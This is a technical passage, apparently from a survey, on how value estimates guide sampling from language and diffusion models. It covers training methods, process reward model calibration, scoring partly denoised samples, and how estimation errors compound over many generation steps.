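| Soft reinforcement learning | (log E_p[V̂(x_{h+1}) given x_h] − log V̂(x_h))², with V̂ fitted to φ at the end | V* | local |

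**Regression on rollouts.** The expected squared error at a prefix is the variance of the rollout outcomes plus (V* − V̂)². The variance doesn't depend on V̂, so the error is smallest when V̂ = V*. One rollout per prefix can be enough, because the network averages over similar prefixes. The prefixes can come from anywhere, as long as the base model writes the continuations. In some descriptions of controlled decoding, including that of Rashid and colleagues, the network fits the reward r instead of the tilt φ, so it learns the mean reward.

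FUDGE treats the outcome as a yes-or-no label, which requires a tilt between 0 and 1. Its loss has the same optimum as squared error but penalizes errors at small values far more. Suppose V* is 0.01 and the network predicts 0.001. Squared error penalizes this as much as predicting 0.509 when V* is 0.5, since both predictions miss by 0.009. For the sampler, however, the first estimate is off by a factor of ten and the second by only 2%. The first error raises FUDGE's loss almost 90 times as much as the second.

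**Contrastive twist learning.** Zhao and colleagues match the distribution over prefixes at each length. Each update raises log V̂ on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the current π̂_h. Writing out the KL divergence gives

KL(π_h ‖ π̂_h) = E_{π_h}[ log( V*(x_h)/V̂(x_h) ) ] + log( Ẑ_h/Z ),

where Ẑ_h is the sum of p(x_h)V̂(x_h) over all prefixes of length h. The first term is an average of logarithmic global errors, and the second removes any constant factor. Such a factor shows up as a local error if it changes with length, although it does not affect the sampler.

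This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a V̂ close to zero on prefixes that have substantial probability under the target. Zhao and colleagues also match the target separately at each prefix length, hoping that a poor fit at the first few token positions will not make the sampler discard prefixes that lead to good texts.

**Density-ratio classification.** A classifier learns to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's, and its odds estimate π_h/p, which equals V*/Z. In the two-token example from the previous section, B begins 5/6 of the correct texts and half of all texts, so its ratio is 5/3, which equals 0.5/0.3. For A, the ratio is 1/3, which equals 0.1/0.3.

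Both this method and contrastive learning need samples from the target, even though producing those samples is the goal. Zhao and colleagues use rejection sampling where the base model succeeds often enough, and otherwise weight its complete texts by their tilt. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand tries, it must generate about a thousand texts for each positive example. Regression also gets few positive examples, since 999 of its 1,000 labels are zero.

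**Soft reinforcement learning** fits the recursion directly and can train on any collection of prefixes. It needs no rollouts to the end, but the reward enters only at the last step, so early values can be no better than the later values they are trained on. Zhu and Lu classify this approach as controlling local error and rollout regression as controlling global error. The difference matters over long texts, because local errors of 1% at each of 200 steps, all in the same direction, compound to a global error of a factor of 7.3.

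The logarithms cause two practical problems. A tilt of 0 has no finite logarithm, so a target that keeps only correct answers needs a small positive floor on the tilt. And when a step is a whole sentence, the sampler can't sum over all possible next steps. If the loss uses one random next step instead, the fit moves toward the average of log V̂ rather than the logarithm of the average. For next values of 1 and 100 with equal chance, the fit gives 10 instead of the correct 50.5. Working without logarithms and multiplying the errors from two independently drawn next steps avoids this kind of bias. This is called double sampling, and Zhu and Lu suggest it to make rollout regression control local error.

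### Process reward models

For reasoning tasks, the usual value estimate is a process reward model. Its training labels may come from people who mark individual steps as right or wrong, or from rollouts that measure how often a generator reaches the correct answer from a given step. Zhou and colleagues note that human labels are often prohibitively expensive.

A model trained on human marks estimates whether the steps so far are sound, which can differ greatly from the chance of finishing correctly. A model trained on rollout success rates estimates that chance, but only for the generator that wrote the rollouts. If training instead labels a step 1 whenever at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, the model learns the chance of at least one success in eight. A prefix with a success rate of 0.1 then gets 0.57 and one with 0.5 gets 0.996, so a fivefold difference in V* shrinks to a factor of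 1.75.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines success probability relative to a specified language model that continues the solution. It reports that state-of-the-art process reward models often overestimate this probability. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise describes overestimation as typical of process reward models that have not been recalibrated.

The effect of scoring errors depends on how one uses the scores. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate requires only the right ranking, which any increasing transformation of the true probability preserves. Sampling in proportion to the scores also requires the right ratios between them. In the two-token example, squaring the true values 0.1 and 0.5 leaves B ahead of A but raises the probability of choosing B from 83% to 96%. Adding 0.3 to both values lowers it to 67%, while doubling both leaves it at 83% because their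 ratio stays the same.

Overestimates matter most when the score determines how many attempts each problem gets. *Know What You Don't Know* uses estimated success probabilities this way. If the estimate is 0.5, five attempts should bring the chance of at least one success above 95%. If the true probability is 0.1, five attempts give only a 41% chance, and reaching 95% takes 29 attempts.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures calibration by comparing each predicted score with the success rate of rollouts from the same prefix. Its Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two. A variant called Positive Brier counts only predictions that are too high. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into ten bins of equal width and averages the gap between predicted and observed success across the bins, weighting each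 bin by its number of predictions.

A low expected calibration error doesn't guarantee useful guidance. In the two-token example, a model that assigns 0.3 to both A and B is perfectly calibrated, because texts from the base model are correct 30% of the time. But equal scores give the sampler no guidance, so it picks A and B equally often. The failure does show up in the Brier score, which is 0.04.

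Rollout noise also affects the measurement. With eight rollouts per prefix and a true success rate of 0.5, even a perfect model has an expected Brier score of about 0.03. About half of that counts as overestimation. Small differences between models therefore mean little unless there are many rollouts.

Recalibration adjusts the scores after training. One approach, quantile regression, predicts a range for the success probability, so a cautious user can act on its lower end. Separately fitted quantiles can be inconsistent, for example when the 10% quantile lies above the 20% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* avoids this by using conditional optimal transport to learn the whole quantile function as one increasing curve.

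### Errors that more data does not remove

Zhu and Lu name three sources of error in rollout regression: a finite sample, a network that cannot represent V*, and training that stops short of the best fit. More rollouts reliably reduce only the first. If the network is trained to predict something other than V*, such as the mean reward or a win probability, more rollouts only bring its predictions closer to that quantity.

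The training set may also lack the prefixes that the sampler will reach. In the earlier example, the target raises a favoured choice from probability 1/4 to 1/2 at each step, so a prefix of ten favoured choices appears about once in a million texts from the base model and about once in a thousand from the exact sampler. A training set of a hundred thousand base-model texts probably doesn't contain it. Adding more base-model texts fills this gap very slowly. Taking the prefixes from a steered sampler and letting the base model continue them is far more efficient, and the regression losses allow it.

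Steering also favors prefixes on which V̂ is too high. Suppose many candidates have the same true value, and V̂ is 50% too low for half of them and 50% too high for the other half. The estimates are right on average, but a sampler that chooses in proportion to V̂ picks an overestimated candidate three times as often as an underestimated one, so V̂ is on average 25% too high on the chosen prefixes. A test on randomly chosen prefixes would not reveal this bias.

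Finally, a new version of the base model, a different prompt or a lower sampling temperature changes the continuations, and so changes V* for every prefix. Rashid and colleagues point out that controlled decoding needs new rollouts and new training for each new base model. Scores learned from annotated text are easier to reuse. Deng and Raffel used the same small toxicity scorer to reduce toxicity in both GPT-2 Large and LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. The chance of completing a half-written proof depends much more on the model that writes the rest than toxicity does, because toxic wording is often already visible in the prefix.

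## Scoring partly denoised samples

A toxicity scorer can be applied to half a sentence, but a partly denoised diffusion sample is usually unlike anything the reward model was built for. A model that rates photographs is trained on clean photographs, not on heavily noised ones. Many image generators also work on a compressed version of the image, so a decoder has to turn the state into pixels before it can be rated. In a noisy molecule, atoms can overlap, and a physics simulation then returns an enormous energy that has little to do with the finished molecule. A partly masked text contains symbols that were not in an ordinary text classifier's training data.

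V* depends on what the state will turn into, so a reward model that tolerates noise would still not be enough. Most methods therefore predict the clean sample and score the prediction.

### Tweedie's formula

The usual prediction is x̂(z_t), the average of all clean samples that could lie behind the noisy state z_t. It follows from the density of noisy states. With the mixture from the first section, that density is

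p_t(z) = ∫ p(x) · N(z; √ᾱ_t · x, 1 − ᾱ_t) dx,

where N(z; m, s) is the bell curve with mean m and variance s. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to z multiplies it by (√ᾱ_t · x − z)/(1 − ᾱ_t). Dividing the result by p_t(z) turns the integral into an average over x given z:

∇ log p_t(z) = ( √ᾱ_t · E[x | z] − z ) / (1 − ᾱ_t).

Solving for the average gives Tweedie's formula:

x̂(z) = E[x | z] = ( z + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p_t(z) ) / √ᾱ_t.

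If the network predicts the noise ε, as many diffusion networks do, the same quantity is (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂)/√ᾱ_t. The sampler already computes it at every step, so it requires no extra pass through the network.

Dividing by √ᾱ_t also magnifies the network's errors. An error in the predicted noise enters x̂ multiplied by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, which is 1 at ᾱ_t = 0.5, about 10 at 0.01 and about 100 at 0.0001.

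Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, predict a velocity v that points from data toward noise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) gives the clean prediction for these models as z_t − σ_t · v, where σ_t is the noise scale. These models usually add no randomness after the initial noise. In that case, each state leads to only one finished image, and V* is the tilt of that image. The prediction x̂ is still an average over many images, even though the sampler will reach only one of them.

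### Two errors in the shortcut

The shortcut sets V̂(z_t) = φ(x̂(z_t)), whereas the true value is the average of φ(x) over the possible clean samples. So it replaces an average of tilts by the tilt of an average. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, split this replacement into two steps for the tilt exp(r/β):

β · log E[ exp(r(x)/β) | z_t ] ≈ E[ r(x) | z_t ] ≈ r(x̂(z_t)).

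The first step swaps the soft value for the mean reward, which can only lower the estimate. The second can push it either way.

Suppose the clean sample is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that x̂ = 0. Let the reward be −(|x| − 1)² and β = 0.2. Both possible outcomes have a reward of 0, so V* = 1. The shortcut uses the reward at x̂, which is −1, and returns e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which is too low by a factor of about 148. If the reward is −x² instead, both outcomes have a reward of −1 and V* is e⁻⁵, but the shortcut returns 1, which is too high by the same factor.

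In both cases the mean reward equals the soft value, so the whole error comes from scoring the mean, a value that can never occur. With the reward r(x) = x, the whole error comes instead from using the mean reward in place of the soft value. The mean reward and the reward of the mean are both 0, so the shortcut returns 1. But V* is (e⁵ + e⁻⁵)/2, or about 74, because the tilt weights the good outcome heavily.

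These examples assume a reward formula that holds everywhere, even at 0. A learned reward model adds its own error, because x̂ is a blur of many images and the model wasn't trained on such blurs. *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the blur skews the ranking toward simpler images. Standard reward models tend to give higher scores to fine detail and sharp edges. Half-finished images that already have sharp edges tend to be simple and cartoonish, so they rank above images that would have ended up richer.

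### How the error changes with noise

In the ±1 example, Bayes' rule gives x̂(z) = tanh( √ᾱ_t · z/(1 − ᾱ_t) ). The table shows the shortcut's error for the three rewards at z = √ᾱ_t, the state that +1 becomes when the noise draw is zero, again with β = 0.2.

| ᾱ_t (share of signal) | x̂ | Reward for being near ±1 | Reward for being near 0 | Reward equal to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 134 times too low | 148 times too high | 71 times too low |
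| 0.1 | 0.11 | 52 times too low | 140 times too high | 47 times too low |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 10 times too low | 89 times too high | 20 times too low |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.3 times too low | 8.2 times too high | 2.9 times too low |
| 0.75 | 0.995 | correct to 0.1% | 1.05 times too high | 1.02 times too low |

The error shrinks as the clean sample becomes more certain, but how quickly it shrinks depends on the reward. Halfway through, at ᾱ_t = 0.5, one of the three estimates is nearly right, while another is still off by a factor of eight.

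The huge factors in the top row do little harm because x̂ is close to 0 for every state near pure noise. All states therefore have nearly the same error, and a common factor doesn't affect the sampler. The shortcut gives almost no guidance there. It does more harm at middling noise levels, where some states already favor one final value and others don't. With the reward for being near ±1, V* is 1 for every state, so the exact sampler would draw the same samples as the base model. But at ᾱ_t = 0.5, the shortcut rates z = 0.71 about 112 times as high as z = 0, which favors neither value. With the reward for being near 0, it rates z = 0 18 times as high as z = 0.71, although V* is again the same for both.

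In images, the coarse layout settles early in denoising and fine texture late. Guimarães and Perona argue that early scores are therefore useful for checking whether a picture matches its prompt, but less useful for judging aesthetic quality, which depends more on late detail.

### Measurements

Comparing estimates with V* takes many rollouts, so the cleanest evidence comes from toy problems. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 100 noise levels on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Its one-step predictions were fairly accurate near the clean end and essentially random near the noisy end. In their two-dimensional tests, they also ran 1,000 rollouts from each of a set of noisy states to get near-exact soft values. They found that the shortcut had high bias and high variance against these values, and that both generally got worse with more noise.

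For large image models, most available measurements are of ranking. Yu and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts with Flux, in 35 deterministic steps, and scored the clean predictions at each stage. They compared the ranking at each stage with the ranking of the finished images, which is also the true ranking by V* because each state has only one continuation. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones; with no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. They also measured how often the image that ends up best survives if only the top-scoring fraction continues, averaged over fractions from 10% to 90%; random scores would give 50%.

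| Steps completed | τ, ordinary reward model | Pairs in the right order | Best image survives | τ after fine-tuning | Best image survives after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 35 | 0.258 | 63% | 71% | 0.410 | 81% |
| 14 of 35 | 0.521 | 76% | 86% | 0.645 | 92% |
| 21 of 35 | 0.693 | 85% | 94% | 0.736 | 96% |

A fifth of the way through denoising, the ordinary score picks the better of two images only somewhat more often than chance. That is enough to discard the worst candidates but not to pick the best one. These comparisons only rank images made for the same prompt, so they don't test the ratios between estimates, which sampling in proportion to V̂ also depends on.

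Researchers disagree somewhat about how inaccurate the early predictions are. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, score predictions made from pure noise to choose good starting points. They argue that these predictions are now precise enough because developers distil many generators, retraining them to follow straighter paths. If a path is perfectly straight, a single extrapolation gives the finished image exactly. Yoon and colleagues name Flux among the models that use such techniques, yet Yu and colleagues found a τ of only 0.258 for Flux after seven steps. Straighter paths probably help, but early scores still don't distinguish well between similar images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) also report that one-step predictions are inaccurate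 or carry little signal at high noise.

### Looking further ahead

When x̂ is good enough, few alternatives need less computation than scoring it. Guimarães and Perona timed a method that scores eight candidates a quarter of the way through and the best four of them at the halfway point. They compared it with finishing four images and keeping the best, which takes the same number of denoising steps. Decoding and scoring added 13% to the running time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and under 5% on the much larger Stable Diffusion 3.5. The added share is larger for generators that need only a few steps, as Yu and colleagues point out, and for slow reward models.

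**Complete continuations.** Another way to score a noisy state is to have the base model finish it K times and average the tilts. This removes both errors, because the completions are clean and each tilt is computed before averaging. The estimate still has sampling noise, as it does with text rollouts. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each completion runs all the remaining steps.

If the rest of the path is deterministic, one completion is enough to score a partly denoised sample. *TDM-R1* (2026), which trains few-step image models by reinforcement learning, uses deterministic paths for this reason. But if the actual sampler is random, a deterministic completion can estimate the value poorly. In the ±1 example with the reward r(x) = x, a state just above 0 ends at +1 and scores 148, while a state just below 0 ends at −1 and scores 0.0067. Both have a true value of about 74.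 A single deterministic completion also had high bias and variance in the two-dimensional tests of *Diffusion Tree Sampling*.

An option that takes less compute is to denoise a little further before predicting the clean image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that five extra steps give a strong reward signal with little additional compute. The extra steps sharpen the prediction, but they do not recover the average over different outcomes.

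**One-step endpoints.** A flow map is a network trained to jump between any two noise levels of a deterministic path in a single pass. Jumping straight to the end gives a sharp image to score. In *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026), each guided step takes one pass to compute the endpoint and another to make the step, or a single pass if the endpoint is reused for the step. Reusing the endpoint worked better when the total compute budget was small.

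An ordinary flow map always returns the same endpoint for the same state, so it can't show how varied the outcomes are. *Diamond Maps* (2026) trains a random version that draws a different possible clean image on each pass, so the tilts can be averaged over K passes. Another approach in the paper is to add noise back to the state and apply an ordinary flow map. This also varies the endpoints, but not with the right probabilities, so the average needs a correction.

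**Value networks.** One can also train a network to predict the value directly from the noisy state and the noise level. Uehara and colleagues list two training methods, Monte Carlo regression and soft Q-learning, which are the diffusion counterparts of the rollout regression and soft reinforcement learning used for text. For regression, the base model generates a finished sample x, the reward function scores it once, and every noisy state along the path becomes a training example with the label φ(x). If the base model reverses the noising process accurately, adding fresh noise to x produces equally valid examples for any noise level. Steering then needs no reward calls until the end, which helps when the reward is a slow simulation.

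Yu and colleagues used an intermediate version to get the fine-tuned results in the table above. Their network still takes the decoded prediction x̂ as input, but they trained it to output the reward of the finished image. They trained it on four images for each of 5,000 prompts, moving gradually from nearly clean images to noisier ones. When they used the scores to discard candidates early, fine-tuning raised the final reward from 1.582 to 1.820 for ImageReward but barely changed it for the other two reward models. Because the labels are rewards rather than tilts, the network learns the mean reward, not V*.

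Other scorers skip the decoder. The reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) takes noisy inputs and their noise level. *Through the PRISM* (2026) adds a small scoring head to a frozen video generator and reports much higher accuracy than pixel-based reward models under heavy noise. Accuracy here means agreement with preferences, so the result is evidence about ranking, not about the size of V̂.

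To compare costs, take a 50-step sampler that scores one candidate after each of the first 49 steps.

| What gets a score | Extra network passes | Reward calls | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction x̂ | 0 | 49 | Tilt of an average, and blur |
| x̂ after five extra steps | 245 | 49 | The same, at lower noise |
| One flow-map endpoint | 0 or 49 | 49 | One outcome stands for all |
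| Four random one-step endpoints | 196 | 196 | Sampling noise, imperfect training |
| Four complete continuations | 4,900 | 196 | Sampling noise |
| The noisy state, with a value network | 49, often through a smaller network | 0 | Training error |

The 4,900 passes for complete continuations would generate 98 finished images. With the same compute, plain best-of-N could plausibly do as well, unless the sampler scores only a few well-chosen steps or reuses the continuations, as tree search does.

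### Masked text

For each masked position, a masked diffusion model's network outputs a probability for every token, so there is no average sentence to score. The usual approach draws a token for each masked position independently from these probabilities, scores the filled-in text, and averages the tilts over K such fillings. Averaging the tilts is correct, but drawing the tokens independently samples the fillings from the wrong distribution.

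The network gives each position's probabilities separately, so the fillings contain mistakes like the earlier "New Angeles". Suppose a text has ten gaps of two tokens, and each gap should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal chance. Each gap then comes out wrong half the time, and all ten come out right in only one of 1,024 fillings on average. A base model that unmasks one token at a time sees "New" before it chooses "York", so it can get all ten right every time. If the tilt is 1 for a text without such mistakes and 0 otherwise, V* is 1, but the average over K fillings approaches 1/1,024 as K grows. With K = 16, there is a 98% chance that all 16 fillings contain mistakes. Once one token in each gap is visible, these mistakes no longer occur, so here too the estimate improves as generation goes on.

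Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, note that the average does converge to the true value if each completion goes through all the remaining denoising steps. This brings back the computation needed for full continuations.

Experiments by Dang and colleagues show how much incoherent fillings can hurt. They steered a small masked model toward grammatical sentences of up to 50 tokens, using a particle method that keeps or drops partial texts based on their estimated rewards. With 16 particles and random fillings, a classifier judged 76.2% of the outputs acceptable. Best-of-16, which scores only finished texts, reached 96.9%. Choosing the fillings with a beam method instead raised the particle method to 94.8%. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance. More coherent fillings may also have helped,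 since grammar depends on how words fit together.

Random fillings work better for toxicity, which depends more on individual words. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* uses toxic text as a test target. With four particles and K = 4, a basic particle method produced toxic text 25% of the time, compared with 2% for best-of-N. Raising K to 16 increased the rate to 31%. With eight particles, the same change increased it from 57% to 67%. Across ten configurations, the larger K always increased the rate, by 1 to 17 percentage points. The fillings come from probabilities that the network has already computed, so a larger K requires only more reward calls.

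The estimates also got less useful as the scored passage got longer. With eight particles and K = 4, the basic method's success rate fell from 57% for a 50-token passage to 29% for 300 tokens. The paper attributes this partly to noisier and less predictive reward estimates, although longer toxic passages are also rarer to begin with.

Averaging token probabilities instead of drawing tokens makes the predicted sample blurry again. *Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) predicts an endpoint for discrete data as a soft mixture of tokens. It found that scoring a definite choice of tokens consistently gave stronger guidance than scoring the mixture.

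Process reward models are meant for solutions written in order, so they don't solve the problem on their own. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) found them unreliable on texts with gaps in arbitrary places, and used complete rollouts from intermediate states instead. Generating in blocks avoids the gaps. For maths problems, Dang and colleagues had LLaDA generate blocks of 32 tokens and scored the text only at the end of each block, when the partial sample is an ordinary prefix that a process reward model can score without any fillings.

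## How small errors compound over many steps

A sampler that writes a 500-token text relies on its value estimate 500 times, and the estimate is a little wrong each time. The simplest way to use V̂ is to put it where V* stood in the exact sampler. From x_h, the sampler then moves to x_{h+1} with probability

p(x_{h+1} | x_h) · V̂(x_{h+1}) / A(x_h), where A(x_h) = Σ p(x_{h+1} | x_h) · V̂(x_{h+1}).

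Here A(x_h) is the average of V̂ one step later under the base model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the uncorrected guided sampler, which follows a single trajectory and never revises a step. Zhu and Lu note that many communities use it under different names, including locally constrained decoding for text and value-based decoding for diffusion.

### The product formula

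Multiplying the H steps gives the probability that the sampler takes a whole path. The target gives the same path the probability p(path) · φ(x_H)/Z. Dividing the second by the first cancels the base model's probabilities. If V̂ equals the tilt on finished samples, the last V̂ cancels against φ as well, which leaves

target / sampler = A(x₀)/Z × A(x₁)/V̂(x₁) × A(x₂)/V̂(x₂) × … × A(x_{H−1})/V̂(x_{H−1}).

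The first factor is the same for every sample. The rest is a product of one ratio per step, the average of V̂ one step later divided by the current V̂. If V̂ only approximates the tilt φ on finished samples, there is one more factor, φ(x_H)/V̂(x_H).

The formula gives the right correction in the two-token example. Adding 0.3 to both true values gives V̂(A) = 0.4 and V̂(B) = 0.8, while the averages one step later are still 0.1 and 0.5. The ratios are therefore 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 after A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after B. Multiplying them by the first factor, 0.6/0.3 = 2, gives 0.5 and 1.25, so the target should give texts that start with A half the probability that the sampler gives them, and texts that start with B 1.25 times as much. This matches the actual probabilities, since the sampler starts with A 1/3 of the time and B 2/3 of the time, when it should do so 1/6 and 5/6 of the time.

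Apart from the constant Z, every term comes from the base model and V̂, so a sampler can compute the product as it goes and use it as a correcting weight. For diffusion, the formula compares paths, and many paths end at the same image, so a sampler can favour the wrong paths and still produce roughly the right images. The total variation distance between the distributions of finished samples is never larger than the distance between the distributions of paths, and for autoregressive text the two are equal.

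### Wrong estimates that do not compound

If V̂ satisfies the recursion for V*, every ratio in the product is 1. As noted earlier, such a V̂ is the true value for the tilt given by its own scores on finished samples. The sampler is therefore exact for that tilt, which may be the wrong one.

The only remaining error is the difference between V̂ and φ on finished samples, and it enters once. If the two are always within a factor of 1.1 of each other, the total variation distance from the target is at most 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, for text of any length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for estimates of this kind, the sampler's error does not grow with length.

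One way to guarantee the recursion is to take a second language model p′ and set V̂(x_h) = p′(x_h)/p(x_h). The average of this ratio one step later is again p′(x_h)/p(x_h), because the second model's next-token probabilities sum to 1. The guided sampler is then the second model. Estimates that satisfy the recursion by construction are called implicit value functions. Training a network by regression on rollouts does not enforce the recursion. Rohatgi and colleagues cite evidence that implicit value functions guide token choices better than networks trained to output a value directly, and suggest that consistency is the reason. They add that implicit functions may be harder to learn.

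### Global and local error

In this notation, the global error introduced earlier is G(x_h) = V̂(x_h)/V*(x_h), and the local error is V̂(x_h)/A(x_h). The product formula contains only the reciprocals of local errors.

The two are closely related. Replace V̂ by G · V* in the definition of A(x_h). Since the exact sampler moves to each next state with probability p · V*(next)/V*(now), the result is

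A(x_h) = V*(x_h) × (average of G(x_{h+1}) under the exact sampler).

The local error is therefore the current global error divided by its average one step later under the exact sampler, so it measures how much the global error changes in one step. According to Zhu and Lu, if global errors stay within a factor of 1 + ε, local errors stay within (1 + ε)², but local errors within 1 + ε guarantee only that global errors stay within (1 + ε)^H. Global errors within 1% thus keep local errors within about 2%, whereas small local errors can compound into a large drift in V̂.

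Such a drift does no harm if every partial sample of the same length shares it, but it does if it depends on an earlier choice. Suppose a text starts with 0 or 1, and the target gives each a probability of 1/2. After a 1, V̂ is 1% higher than its next-step average at each of the following 200 steps, and after a 0 it is exact. The 1% errors compound, so V̂ rates the opening 1 too high by a factor of 1.01^200 ≈ 7.3, and the sampler picks it 88% of the time.

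A bound on the global error rules this out. If the estimates for both openings are within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, the sampler picks 1 with probability at most 0.548, however long the text is. But a long text contains many choices, and each can be slightly off.

### A 10% error after one letter

Rohatgi and colleagues show what this does in the earlier three-letter model, in which the base model writes a, b and c with equal probability and the target forbids c. The exact sampler writes a and b with probability 1/2 each. If V̂ is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise, the sampler writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

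The target and the sampler each give equal probability to all texts with the same number of a's. The distance between them is therefore the distance between their distributions of the number of a's, which is easy to calculate.

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, sampler | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
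| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the length, but the random spread grows only with the square root of the length. At 10,000 letters, the gap is almost five standard deviations, so the two distributions barely overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it is close to its maximum, where ε is the relative error after the letter "a" and H is the length. To keep the distance at or below 0.1, the error must be no more than about 5% for 100 letters and 0.5% for 10,000.

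In the product formula, each a contributes a factor of 1.05/1.1 and each b a factor of 1.05. For a text of 100 letters with equal numbers of a's and b's, the product is 1.12, so its probability is nearly right. The sampler writes any given 100-letter text with 60 a's 2.3 times as often as it should, and the text that is all a's 105 times as often.

But none of the sampler's texts contains a c, so the error does no harm if someone needs only one valid text. It matters when someone needs the right distribution, for example to get varied test cases or to estimate how common a feature is among correct answers.

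When the global error is bounded, compounding cannot be much worse than in this example. The KL divergence between two samplers is the sum of their average divergences at each step. If global errors stay within a factor κ, Hoeffding's lemma limits each step's divergence to (log κ)²/2. Since twice the squared total variation distance is at most the KL divergence, the total variation distance after H steps is at most ½ · log κ · √H. For κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.48 at 100 steps, and beyond about 440 steps it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it is no longer informative. Rohatgi and colleagues give a looser bound, proportional to H.

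An exponential tilt turns an error of η in the soft value into a factor of exp(η/β), so even a good reward model can make V̂ inaccurate. At β = 0.1, an error of less than 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 makes V̂ 10% too high. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) makes the same point and proposes a filter instead, which samples from the base model but excludes tokens whose estimated value falls below a threshold. Errors then matter only for tokens close to the threshold, so when few tokens are that close, the filter has a smaller worst-case total variation distance than exponential weighting. But each distance is measured from the method's own error-free version, and even an error-free filter does not sample from the tilted target.

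### An estimate that is one step late

The errors need not be random. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates H fair random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/H. The tilt is then e raised to the number of ones, and the exact sampler generates each bit as a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Suppose the estimate V̂ is the true value from one step earlier, so V̂(x_h) = V*(x_{h−1}).

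This estimate is always within a factor of 1.86 of the true value and contains all the information about earlier bits. But it is the same for both candidates for the next bit, so the sampler chooses between them at random and reproduces the base model exactly. The average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73. After subtracting the KL penalty, the shortfall is about 0.12 for samples of any length.

These delays arise naturally because a finished sentence or line of code is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. The forbidden-letter check that allowed "hamburg" is an extreme case because it detects the problem only when an "e" appears.

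Rohatgi and colleagues also built a task in which training produces a delay. The text consists of blocks of bits. In each block, the base model chooses all bits but the last at random, then sets the last to 0 if the number of ones so far is even and to 1 if it is odd. The reward is 1 if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit decides the outcome of its block, but to predict that outcome from it, a network must learn to tell odd counts from even ones, which is known to be hard for gradient-based training. One bit later, the network only has to read the result. With eight blocks of five bits, networks learned the value much faster at the last bit than at the bit before it. A sampler that guesses each deciding bit gets ten blocks right once in 1,024 tries on average.

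They found a similar pattern with a small language model that completes strings of brackets. The guided sampler's fatal mistakes occurred most often at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions. On average, V̂ fell rapidly over the positions that followed, so the network detected many bad openings only after the sampler had chosen them.

### Bounds from the local error

Zhu and Lu show that if local errors stay within a factor of 1 + ε, then after t steps the sampler's distribution is within a total variation distance of 2tε of the distribution proportional to p(x_t)V̂(x_t). At the last step, this second distribution is the target.

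The proof proceeds one step at a time. The step rule is exact if the sampler's prefixes follow the distribution proportional to p(x_t)A(x_t). The actual prefixes differ from that distribution because they carry error from earlier steps and because there is a new mismatch between V̂(x_t) and A(x_t). Another random step cannot increase the earlier error. Zhu and Lu allow 2ε for each new mismatch, but the calculation that gave 0.048 above shows that ε/2 is enough, so the bound could be tε/2.

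The distance from the target can actually grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the example with the openings 0 and 1, suppose V̂ drifts upward by a factor of 1 + ε per step after a 1 and downward by the same factor after a 0. After t steps, the distance is close to tε/2 while this value is small. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 on a text of 500 tokens, local errors must stay below 0.01% according to the published bound, or 0.04% according to the tighter one. Few trained networks are likely to meet either requirement.

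But an upper bound only limits how large the final error can be, so it doesn't support Zhu and Lu's further conclusion that the uncorrected sampler cannot reach a given accuracy when the local error exceeds the level their bound requires. In the three-letter example, local errors reach 5%, so at 100 letters the bound 2tε is 10. That is uninformative, since the distance can't exceed 1, and the actual distance is 0.19. Overestimates and underestimates are randomly mixed in this example and largely cancel.

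Drawing only a few candidates per step adds another error. *ETS* (2026) analyses a method that draws M candidates at each guidance step and picks among them by estimated value. Its bound on the total variation distance includes both the estimation error and the error from finite M, and grows in proportion to the number of guidance steps. The paper warns that a single guidance step, which amounts to best-of-N, isn't necessarily best, because it can bring back the exponential computation required when scoring only finished samples.

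### Selection favours overestimates

Steering favours partial samples that V̂ overrates. When a sampler keeps the top-scoring candidate, the expected overestimate grows with the number of candidates it compares. If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is too high by an average of 1.03 standard deviations with four candidates, 1.77 with 16, and 2.34 with 64.

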